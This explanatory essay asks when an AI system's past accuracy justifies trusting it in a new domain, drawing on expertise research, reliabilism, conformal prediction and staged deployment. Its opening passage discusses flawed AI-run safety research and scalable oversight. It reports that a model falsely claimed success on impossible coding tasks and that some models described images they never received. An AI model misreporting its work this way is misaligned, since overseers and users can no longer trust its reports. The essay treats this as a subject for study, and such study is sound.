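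Agents may also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so a reviewer might not look for them. For instance, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Later agents may rely on arguments that no person can follow.

Combining the results of properly conducted studies can also lead to errors. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being mistaken. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are mistaken is about 6 in a million. If they all rest on one assumption that has a 30% chance of being false, that chance is 30%. Agents that share training data and methods are likely to share assumptions.

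Some of the paper's evidence comes from current models. GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples when OpenAI gave it impossible coding tasks. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so they are mainly concerned about later systems.

They also acknowledge that human researchers make systematic mistakes. For example, 19th-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. Experiments eventually corrected them, as usually happens in fields where people can test ideas. Alignment researchers may not get a second chance, because a wrong safety assessment could lead to catastrophe before anyone finds the error. The argument is therefore weaker for tax, where an audit can expose a mistake, though the partner may have to pay for it.

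The paper considers two main remedies. One is to train agents on easier tasks closely related to the real ones. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests before it designs new ones. But to know whether the skill carried over, researchers would have to understand generalization much better than they do now, or be able to judge the new tests.

The other remedy, scalable oversight, gives people better ways to judge the work. They could split a hard question into easier ones, or have two AI systems debate it so that a person has to judge only the decisive point. Some of the smaller questions would still be difficult, and existing methods don't deal well with pieces of evidence that share hidden assumptions. To test both remedies, Bowkis and colleagues suggest more stand-ins, such as tasks that specialists can judge but other people can't, and research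 finished after a model's training data ended.

### Mathematics, where people can check the hardest results

Some of the hardest mathematical results that AI systems have produced are also among the easiest to trust. One concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. For example, the rule (x, y) → (x, y + x²) has an inverse of the same kind, (x, y) → (x, y − x²). A rule's Jacobian determinant describes how the rule stretches space around each point. The conjecture was that a rule has an inverse of the same kind whenever this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

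By July 2026, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which shows that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. A mathematician can check such a counterexample by calculating the determinant and then confirming that two different inputs give the same output, which means the map has no inverse. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that this counterexample is extremely quick to verify, but that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

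Other results need a long proof. In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture, but that is much less work than checking the whole proof.

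In both cases, mathematicians had settled what would count as an answer before anyone had one. Checking an answer also doesn't require the insight that produced it, and the check doesn't become less reliable when the problem is harder. Many other fields have only some of these advantages. In software, for example, tests can miss the input that makes a program fail.

Success in a field with such checks is limited evidence about fields without them because, as Wood noted about the unit distance disproof, a success doesn't show how often models have been wrong. Suppose a model proposes 100 proofs and five are right. If a computer checks them all, mathematicians accept only those five, so every proof they accept is correct. In a field where nobody can check, a user who relied on that model's answers might be right only 5% of the time.

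Some evidence suggests that training on checkable problems helps with problems that are harder to check automatically. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on 2,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program could easily check, then tested it on problems whose answers come in forms such programs often fail to recognise. Accuracy on the test problems rose from 47.1% to 57.1% when the program alone decided the rewards, and to 66.3% when a learned evaluator also graded the answers. A second model improved less, from 27.0% to 30.3% and 32.6% respectively.

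However, the test problems were still mathematics, and the researchers knew the answers. The learned evaluator was also unreliable by itself. At its most lenient setting, it accepted 91.7% of right answers to such problems and 46.4% of wrong ones.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that more training on checkable tasks will be enough for the fuzzy tasks that worry them. Today's models do well at writing, which is a fuzzy task, but people can usually tell good writing from bad, so developers can train for it directly. The models' success at writing is therefore weak evidence that skill carries over to tasks people can't judge.

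Part of the partner's question is like a mathematics problem, because she can check the arithmetic herself once she knows which rule each state applies to her credit. A model that can settle famous conjectures will probably get the arithmetic right, but its proofs are very weak evidence that it can correctly state New York's rule for partners who receive credits from more than one firm.

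## How far do we trust human experts outside the field where they were tested?

The partner could take her question to a human accountant instead. Suppose he has the same record as the AI adviser, with 1,900 right answers out of 2,000, all about employees' own income tax. Most people would expect him to notice that a partnership question is outside his usual work, and if he answered it anyway, many would believe him. Research on expertise gives some support for expecting him to notice, but much less for believing his answer.

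### When experience produces skill

Psychologists long disagreed about whether experts' intuitions deserve trust. Gary Klein, who had studied fire commanders, admired them. The commanders usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out and acted on it if it seemed to work. Daniel Kahneman was sceptical. He had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well, but the assessments barely predicted how candidates did at the training school. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed.

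"Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree" (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain cues that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock picking fails the first condition, because if public information reliably predicted a stock's future price, the current price would already reflect it. Long-term political forecasting fails it too, and in a study by Philip Tetlock, highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers.

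Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true. His record would have made him look like a gifted diagnostician.

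Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argues that competence depends on the task as well as the person. He reviewed evidence on many professions and found real expertise in livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians and accountants, among others, but poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. For example, an auditor may be very good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

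Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the norm. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail, and doctors are expert in some diagnoses but not others. So "accountant" is too broad a reference class for the partner, even though accountants are on Shanteau's list of experts who perform well.

### Chess masters and random positions

The classic evidence that skill depends on familiar material comes from chess. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions to a master, an intermediate player and a novice for five seconds each and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master did far better than the other two when the positions came from real games. When the pieces stood on random squares, he lost this advantage, placing an average of 2 pieces correctly, compared with 2.5 for the intermediate player and 3 for the novice.

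A 1973 study found that stronger chess players recalled random positions no better than weaker ones. Textbooks repeated this result for decades, but it came from only three players. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and in all but the 1973 study the strongest group recalled random positions better than the weakest. The advantage was small. Players rated 400 points higher recalled about five more pieces from real positions and about one more from random ones.

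Their explanation is that masters have stored a huge number of small patterns of pieces, a few of which turn up by chance even on a random board. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts’ memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, found the same effect in fields such as music, programming and bridge. Experts remembered scrambled material better than novices in 49 of 55 comparisons. The average correlation between expertise and recall was 0.41, or 0.29 after correcting for weak results that researchers may never have published.

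Some of the skill therefore survives when chess positions are scrambled, but it doesn't seem to extend beyond chess. According to Gobet and Simon, the few studies that tested chess players' general mental abilities found them no better than other people. All these experiments measured memory rather than the quality of decisions, so they are better evidence for the general point than for any particular figure for how much skill carries over.

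### Surgeons and star analysts in new workplaces

Performance can also depend on the workplace, even when the task stays much the same. *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2006) used patient deaths to compare each heart surgeon's results across the hospitals where he operated during the same period. A surgeon's results at a hospital improved significantly as he did more operations there, but not as he did more elsewhere. Recent practice at one hospital may therefore bring little benefit at another where the surgeon rarely works. The study gives preliminary evidence that familiarity with a hospital's own resources explains this. The finding concerns the gain from recent practice, so it doesn't imply that surgeons lose their basic skill when they work at another hospital.

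*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) followed 1,052 top-ranked stock analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. The rankings came from an annual magazine poll of professional investors. Analysts who changed banks usually covered the same industry for the same clients, often in the same city. Even so, 46% did poorly in the year after the move. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later.

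We should expect some decline in anyone chosen for being at the top, since part of a top ranking is usually luck. But luck alone wouldn't explain why the results varied with the type of move. The fall was steepest for analysts who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. Those who moved between similar banks recovered after two years. A later paper on star analysts, *Can They Take It With Them?*, found no significant decline among those who moved to better-equipped firms or took their teams with them. Much of what looked like an analyst's own skill seems to have come from assistants, databases and salespeople. Yet 85% of the people Groysberg and colleagues interviewed on Wall Street thought an analyst's performance didn't depend on the firm.

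The tax adviser's record could mislead in the same way. If the model earned its 95% with a search tool that the partner's version lacks, she would be like someone who hires an analyst without the team. Her main problem, though, is that she wants to use the adviser on a new subject, whereas the analysts kept working on the same subject in new surroundings.

### Epistemic trespassing

In 2019, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne wrote about "epistemic trespassing." Experts trespass when they judge a question in another field, where they lack the evidence or the skills that its own experts have. One of Ballantyne's examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes. Pauling promoted large doses of vitamin C against colds and cancer, but the medical establishment dismissed him.

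Ballantyne accepts that an outsider can reasonably judge a question in another field if that field has no real experts or if the outsider's own skills carry over. Many questions belong to several fields, and for these he favours working with people from the others. But he warns that trespassers are badly placed to tell whether they have a good excuse, because seeing what they are missing takes knowledge of the other field.

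The first excuse doesn't work for the partner because there are specialists in partnership tax. The second is circular because it depends on what she is trying to find out.

Some experts are better than others at staying within their competence. Kahneman and Klein report that weather forecasters, engineers and logistics specialists typically refuse to judge matters outside it. These professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts are more prone to overconfidence. They get plenty of feedback on their short-term judgements, which makes them confident, but very little on their long-term ones. Experts can't rely on feeling sure, because an intuition that comes from skill feels the same as one that doesn't.

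### What the comparison gets right about AI

The two conditions for skilled intuition apply quite well to learned systems. Training is a form of practice with feedback, but it won't help if the inputs contain no valid cues. If the inputs contain misleading cues, the system may learn those instead. The pneumonia network did this when it could use the hospital to predict the disease, and the typhoid doctor made a similar mistake.

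Human experts are also a lower standard than people often assume. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared experts' judgements with a formula or other mechanical rule. The rule did better in 63 studies, about as well in 65 and worse in only 8. In another study, 29 clinicians used personality tests to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. A researcher then built a formula to imitate each clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because a tired or distracted person may judge the same case differently at different times, while a formula always gives the same answer.

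Kahneman and Klein would use a formula only if there is a body of similar cases to build it from and conditions are unlikely to change. The adviser's record lacks a body of cases similar to the partner's question, so it doesn't meet the first condition.

### A cube called a hippopotamus

In one respect, people could learn more from a human's record than from an AI system's record with the same score. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023) argue in *Learning to Live with Strange Error* that people need to know what a system's errors are like as well as how often it is wrong.

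They imagine an oncologist who has been right in 950 cases out of 1,000 and an AI system that has been right in 990. The oncologist judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy, but the system classifies her as ineligible. Someone who goes only by reliability must side with the system.

Against this, they use an example from a 2020 talk by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A man called Roger looks at photographs and says whether each one shows a cube. He is nearly always right, but when he is wrong, he may call a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys thought a blunder like this should shake our confidence in Roger's other answers, including the correct ones, because it suggests he wasn't recognising cubes in the way we had supposed.

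We are prone to the same errors as other people, so we have a rough idea of where an oncologist is likely to go wrong, and we don't need to spell it out when we quote her score. Nobody has the same background knowledge about a neural network. In one experiment, researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda, and a network classified it as a gibbon with 99% confidence. People rarely make such mistakes under good conditions.

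Rathkopf and Heinrichs define a strange error as one that results from changes to the input that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and that would strike people as wildly wrong if they knew the right answer. The changes don't have to be deliberate, since researchers have collected ordinary, unaltered photographs that produce these errors. A proposed explanation is that people and networks arrange categories differently. People consider a hippopotamus more similar to an elephant than to a cube, but a network may not. Jagged capability is a similar mismatch involving tasks instead of categories.

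### Does a lower error rate matter more?

The chemotherapy example doesn't suit the argument very well, because a patient is either eligible or not, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs acknowledge that it isn't clear a mistake can be radical when there are only two possible answers. In this case, the two accuracy records are a good guide to whom to trust. If the system is right 99% of the time, the oncologist is right 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, then in 1,000 cases the system alone will be right about 49.5 times and the oncologist alone about 9.5 times. When they disagree, the system is therefore right about 84% of the time, which is well below 99% but still favours the system by about five to one.

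When a question has many possible answers, a strange error could do more harm than an ordinary one. Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine a system that diagnoses meningitis in a patient with a brain tumour. Suppose the system makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, all of them strange, and the oncologist makes 50. The system does less harm in total as long as each of its errors is less than five times as harmful as one of hers. Strangeness can also make an error easier to catch. An employee would probably notice if the adviser told him that wages aren't taxable, but the partner could miss a plausible mistake about New York's credits.

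Humphreys suggested accepting only systems whose outputs never differ from the truth by more than a limit that scientists would set by their own sense of similarity. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no finite set of tests can prove a system will always stay within the limit. The rule would also almost certainly exclude some strange but accurate systems in favour of less strange, less accurate ones. They concede that this is hard to justify where accuracy helps patients more than the absence of strangeness does.

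Strange errors matter more when the system moves to a new setting. If the next patient comes from the same distribution as the 1,000 earlier ones, the score already counts the ten errors, however odd they were, and the chance of a mistake is still about 1%. If both the oncologist and the system move to a new hospital, neither score is guaranteed to hold. But her colleagues can guess which cases will give her trouble, such as rare cancers or incomplete records, and get a second opinion on those. They may have no idea which of the system's cases need one. The argument therefore gives the partner little reason to doubt the adviser on employees' questions, but more reason to doubt that its 95% accuracy will hold for partnerships.

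### Knowing one's limits and answering for mistakes

The human accountant may have two other advantages. First, he might tell the partner that he doesn't do partnerships, which would be more useful to her than a confident guess. AI systems don't reliably admit such limits. For example, the models that Asadi and colleagues tested often described images they had not received. But people don't reliably admit their limits either, as the finance professionals show.

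He also has to answer for his mistakes. Bad advice hurts his reputation, so he has a reason to be careful and to turn down work he can't do. A model has no livelihood to lose. Its vendor does, but Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that the engineers may not be to blame for a particular strange error, because they can't foresee what such errors will look like. They would still blame developers and users who know that these errors occur and ignore or conceal the risk. When nobody is to blame, they recommend no-fault compensation for the harm.

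### A model trained on many fields

Comparing AI systems with human experts may also make the systems look more limited than they are. A person needs years to master one field. Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master needs about 10,000 hours of practice. An expert's training and track record therefore usually cover much the same subjects, so a question outside the record is probably outside the training too. A language model, by contrast, can be trained on many fields in which nobody has checked its answers.

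This difference weakens the inference from human trespassers to AI ones. Pauling hadn't trained as a doctor, but the adviser has probably processed more text about partnership tax than the accountant has ever read. But text isn't the same as practice with feedback. Most of a language model's training rewards it for predicting the next word, and it can learn to do that well from pages about partnerships without anyone ever correcting its answers to questions like the partner's. If the vendor also trained the adviser on partnership questions with answers that specialists had checked, it would meet the second of Kahneman and Klein's conditions at least as well as most accountants do.

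## What besides past accuracy can support trust in a new domain?

The adviser's record covers employees' taxes, but the partner's question is about partnerships. Other evidence might support trusting the adviser on that question. The vendor may have built it carefully, specialists may vouch for it, or someone may have examined its internal workings or tested it on partnership questions. Philosophers disagree about what kind of evidence can justify trust in a system nobody fully understands.

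### Instruments and experts

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but argues that past success alone can't justify it. D'Amour and colleagues found that training can produce many models that do equally well on test data but behave differently in use. In many subjects, extreme cases are also much more common than a bell curve would predict, so even a large test set may miss many of the cases a model will be used on.

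Scientists trust instruments without checking every reading, but Duede doesn't think they trust deep learning models for the same reason. A thermometer or a Geiger counter works because a physical process connects it to what it measures. People can rely on such a process before they understand it. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody could yet explain how their lenses bent light, and alchemists used litmus centuries before anyone knew about pH. A computer simulation has no such physical link, but scientists know which principles it follows and when those principles apply. According to Duede, a deep learning model has neither the physical link nor the known principles.

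He also rejects the comparison with experts. A physicist may believe a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it, but this is reasonable only because somebody has checked the proof. Even if a model has reasons for its outputs, nobody can inspect them.

The argument about thermometers is less convincing than the one about experts. Early users learned to trust thermometers by comparing readings, and people can compare a model's outputs with the truth in the same way. But mercury expands smoothly, so a thermometer that is right at 10°C and 30°C will be about right at 20°C, even if nobody has tested it there. Nobody knows a similar fact about the model, which may answer two questions correctly and miss one that seems to lie between them.

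Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification. He thinks techniques for studying how models behave may eventually provide it.

### Signs of reliability outside the model

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend computational reliabilism, which they developed for computer simulations. On this view, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if no one can see inside the system.

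*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning. Durán uses "reliability" to mean a tendency to give right answers, which is more than a record of having given them. He looks for evidence of this tendency in sound technical performance, a connection with established science, and acceptance by competent communities after testing and debate.

Durán uses a 2016 study to show why technical performance isn't enough. Wu and Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell "criminal" from "non-criminal" faces, and it reached an AUC of 0.954. (Durán treats this as 95% accuracy, but AUC measures how well a system ranks cases.) When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán still considers the network unreliable because who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions,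 and the network wasn't connected to any research on them.

Durán's favourable example is BenevolentAI, which proposed the arthritis drug baricitinib as a treatment for COVID-19. The system drew on known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, so researchers could see how the proposal fitted existing knowledge. Other scientists then warned that the drug might weaken some patients' defences against viruses. The researchers largely accepted this concern, and further laboratory tests supported their proposal. But those tests would have been just as good evidence if the idea had come from a system with no scientific basis. Durán acknowledges that clinical trials could justify belief in such a system's proposal.

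It would help the partner to know that the vendor had given the adviser both states' current partnership rules, or that partnership specialists had reviewed and approved its answers. General praise for the vendor's engineering would help less, because well-built software can still lack a tax rule.

### Do these signs carry over?

The supporting evidence may also come from the old domain. If the accountants who vouch for the adviser have seen only its answers to employees, their approval, like its record, doesn't cover the new domain.

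Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable in one place and not in another. He cites Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgement. American hospitals' approval was clearly a poor guide to how doctors elsewhere would judge the system, although their disagreement doesn't prove that it was wrong, and IBM had reportedly exaggerated its success.

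Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, apply the theory to people who work with AI. They count it as a sign of reliability when a person and an AI system have done better together than either did alone. They acknowledge that one can establish this only once the right answers are known, and that it is unclear whether the advantage lasts when the data shift or the AI changes. The advantage is also only relative, so a team that is right 50% of the time qualifies if the person alone is right 40% of the time and the system alone 45%.

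Durán leaves open how to weigh conflicting signs. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions how such signs support a system's results, and whether one can judge a system's reliability without considering its internal features.

Humphreys' point about the man who called a cube a hippopotamus is also an objection to this theory, since one grave error may be reason enough to withdraw trust even if it hardly changes the error rate. Durán (2025) replies in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* that people should first run the system again to see whether the error was a random fault. If it recurs, they should find out which sign of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. For example, a face recognition system may have been reliable only for uncovered faces, so its users should stop relying on it when people wear surgical masks. In another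 case, the software NarxCare wrongly flagged a woman as a drug misuser because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name.

This advice is sensible after a failure but less helpful beforehand. The designers could have foreseen trouble with masks, because they had built the system for uncovered faces, but the pets would have been much harder to anticipate.

### Could the answer easily have been wrong?

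In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, Vandenburgh (2023) argues that reliability isn't enough for trust, and that users should trust a system only if they are in a position to *know* that its outputs are correct. Many philosophers hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if it is "safe", meaning that it could not easily have been wrong. Someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock has a true belief but doesn't know the time, because she would have been wrong if she had looked a minute later.

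Vandenburgh imagines a COVID-19 detector whose only error is mistaking SARS, a related disease, for COVID-19. In a hospital with 200 COVID-19 patients and two SARS patients, 99% of its positive results are right. In a hospital with 200 COVID-19 patients and 100 SARS patients, only 67% are right. On Vandenburgh's view, even the correct diagnoses in the second hospital aren't knowledge, because each of those patients could easily have had SARS.

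He doesn't require a system to withstand every possible change. A hacker could replace a patient's X-ray, but that risk matters only where such attacks are likely. Likewise, people can learn from what they see even though a clever enough forger could deceive them.

This view explains why a system's users should care about nearby cases that haven't happened yet. But the 67% figure is a good reason to distrust the system in the second hospital, even without a theory of knowledge. The standard may also be too strict for everyday decisions. An employee can reasonably follow a 95% accurate adviser about a small deduction without knowing that this particular answer is right.

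It is also hard to say which cases are nearby. Vandenburgh notes that moving a patient a few centimetres can change most of an X-ray's pixels, although the medical case is the same. This is the similarity problem again, and the partner can't tell how similar two tax questions are by measuring how much their wording differs.

### Fresh checks in the new domain

The most direct evidence would be a random sample of the adviser's answers to partnership questions, checked by a specialist. If 5% of all such answers were wrong, the chance of 59 right answers in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So 59 answers without an error rule out an error rate above 5% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 such answers.

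A good adviser can easily fail the test with 59 answers. One that is wrong 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of getting all 59 right, and one that is wrong 5% of the time will nearly always fail. A test that allows one error needs 93 answers to exclude an error rate above 5%. If the adviser is about as good on partnerships as on wages, marking 100 answers would be more realistic. Five errors among them would exclude an error rate above about 10%.

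The calculation assumes that the specialist marks the answers correctly, that the sample represents the questions people will ask, and that the vendor doesn't change the adviser. If the vendor corrects the mistakes the specialist found, she needs new questions, because success on the old ones may show only that the corrections worked. She should also set the number of questions in advance. If she kept going until she saw 59 right answers in a row, even a poor adviser would eventually pass.

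Duede's point about rare cases still applies, because a type of question that makes up 1% of partnership questions has only a 45% chance of appearing in a sample of 59. If the partner's question belongs to such a type, the specialist should sample that type separately. This method can't be used for questions that no specialist can answer.

### A set of answers instead of one

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee for a set of possible answers. Suppose the adviser has to choose between four answers to a question like the partner's: a refund in both states, in New York only, in California only, or in neither. It gives each answer a probability. The vendor builds the sets as follows:

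1. A specialist finds the right answers to 99 questions.
2. For each question, the vendor calculates a score, which is 1 minus the probability the adviser gave to the right answer.
3. The vendor sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 90th as a threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new question, the set includes every answer to which the adviser gives a probability of at least 15%.

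If the new question comes from the same distribution as the 99, the score of its right answer is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, which puts the right answer in the set. For n marked questions and a guarantee of 1 − α, the threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee holds even for a bad adviser, though the adviser's sets may be too large to be useful.

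The guarantee is an average over questions. If a fifth of the questions are unusual, the sets could include the right answer for 98% of routine questions but only 58% of unusual ones, and still meet the 90% target.

It also depends on where the 99 questions came from. If they were all about wages, the adviser could assign 97% probability to a wrong answer about partnerships, and the set would contain only that answer. Under covariate shift, the vendor can correct the set by reweighting the old scores. But if the old questions included none of the new kind, the corrected set has to include every possible answer, so the partner learns nothing from it.

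Another version adjusts the sets during use. For a 90% target, each miss raises the required confidence level nine times as much as each success lowers it. In the long run, about 90% of the sets contain the right answer, even if the questions keep changing. But someone has to find out the right answers, and a long-run average is little help to someone with one question.

The best solution is to use marked partnership questions from the start. As few as nine are enough for a 90% guarantee if the threshold is the highest of their nine scores. But this guarantee also averages over the choice of the nine questions. About one time in 20, the nine will be so unrepresentative that the sets contain the right answer less than 72% of the time.

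### Declining to answer

An adviser could also decline questions it is likely to get wrong. Suppose it would get 70 of 100 partnership questions right, and it declines the 40 it is least sure about. If 25 of the 30 errors are among those 40, it gets 55 of the remaining 60 right, or 92%. If its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, it becomes less useful, because it answers fewer questions and still gets only about 70% of them right.

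So abstention helps in a new domain only if the adviser's confidence still helps distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Confidence can be misleading, as it was for the face classifiers in ODP-Bench, which confidently misclassified blond men. The specialist could check for this by comparing the error rates of the adviser's confident and unconfident answers to partnership questions.

The vendor could instead add a detector for unfamiliar questions. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 questions are about partnerships, and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the others. It would send 67 questions to a specialist, 18 of them about partnerships, and miss two partnership questions. The extra review may be worthwhile to avoid serious mistakes.

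But the adviser can get an unfamiliar question right and a familiar-looking one wrong. Buijsman cites a classifier that labelled an ordinary photograph of a dragonfly on a yellow shovel as a banana. A detector for unusual inputs may not flag such a photograph.

### Looking inside the model

Knowing how a system works can support conclusions that no record of past accuracy can. For example, anyone who knew the tax law could read the formula of the small network that learned tax rates and see, without testing the network, that it would be wrong about high incomes.

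This works because the formula is a complete description of the network. A partial description might leave out something that matters only in the new domain, like the hidden maintenance mode that Ladkin and Littlewood imagined.

Nobody has a complete description of a large language model. Duede noted in 2022 that research on interpreting deep learning models mostly explained how a model responds to particular inputs, and did not find general rules that would show where it fails.

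Many of these methods estimate, after the fact, which parts of an input affected an output. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) describes serious objections to them. For example, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that widely used ones, such as SHAP, can do no better than guessing when people use them to infer how a neural network behaves. Oh still defends such methods as a source of ideas that researchers can test.

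In DeGrave and colleagues' work on COVID-19 detectors, explanations suggested that the detectors were using parts of the X-ray outside the lungs. According to Vandenburgh, the researchers then combined healthy lungs with background features from COVID-19 patients in new images, and the detectors did worse on them. The experiment is much stronger evidence than the explanations alone that the detectors relied on the background.

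Using an irrelevant feature doesn't always cause errors, however. Vandenburgh describes a model that has to report whether x is 0 or 1. It calculates x + 0.3xy, where y is also 0 or 1, and reports 1 if the result is above 0.5. An explanation could correctly show that y affects the calculation, even though the model is right for all four combinations of x and y.

Internal evidence would help the partner most if it revealed a specific gap. If the vendor found that the adviser ignores the number of firms when it calculates New York credits, she would have a strong reason not to rely on it. Finding that the adviser uses this number would help less, because she would still need evidence that it does so correctly.

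### What AI testing can learn from drug trials

Doctors often prescribe drugs even though nobody fully understands how they work. London (2019) argues that medicine gets around this problem with randomised trials, and that medical AI could do the same. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, by Ratti and Zuchowski, builds on this argument.

In one trial, researchers randomly assigned 80,033 women having breast screening to one of two groups. Two people read the scans in one group, and a person working with an AI system read them in the other. In the initial results, the groups had similar cancer detection rates, and the AI group required much less work from staff. The researchers could learn this without knowing how the system recognised cancer, but the result is mainly evidence about similar women, scanners and staff.

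Drug developers usually test a drug on a few people first, then on larger groups if the early results are good. Ratti and Zuchowski stress that this process identifies the dose, the timing, the suitable patients and the limits beyond which the drug may stop being useful, as well as whether it works. They propose keeping similar information about an AI system, including its intended users, data, supporting hardware and software, and how its developers measured performance. A hospital could then compare its own conditions with those under which the system worked.

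Knowledge of a mechanism can help doctors judge how a drug will affect patients unlike those in a trial. If they know that the kidneys remove the drug from the body, they can predict that people with poor kidney function may need a lower dose, even if the trial excluded them. They would still monitor the first such patients carefully, because other mechanisms may also matter.

The comparison between drugs and AI is limited because a vendor can update a model every month, while a drug remains the same molecule after its trial. People's bodies also have much in common, which is one reason to expect a drug to work in someone new. There may be no similar reason to expect an AI adviser that passed a trial on wages and investments to do well on partnerships.

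Staged use is still a sensible way to enter a new domain. A specialist could review every partnership answer before anyone acts on it, then check only a random 10% once the adviser has passed a test like the ones above. If the error rate later rose to 20%, she would have an 87% chance of finding at least one error among the next 100 answers. But about 18 of the 20 wrong answers would probably have reached clients unchecked by then.

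The checking has to continue because the world changes. Buijsman mentions fraud detection systems that treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious. That worked until the pandemic, when many honest customers started buying garden equipment.

Staged use works best when people can find and fix mistakes. A firm can often amend a tax return, though it may owe interest or a penalty. If the first serious mistake could be irreversible, the firm would need to have specialists keep reviewing every answer before anyone acts on it, or have strong evidence of another kind before it starts using the system.
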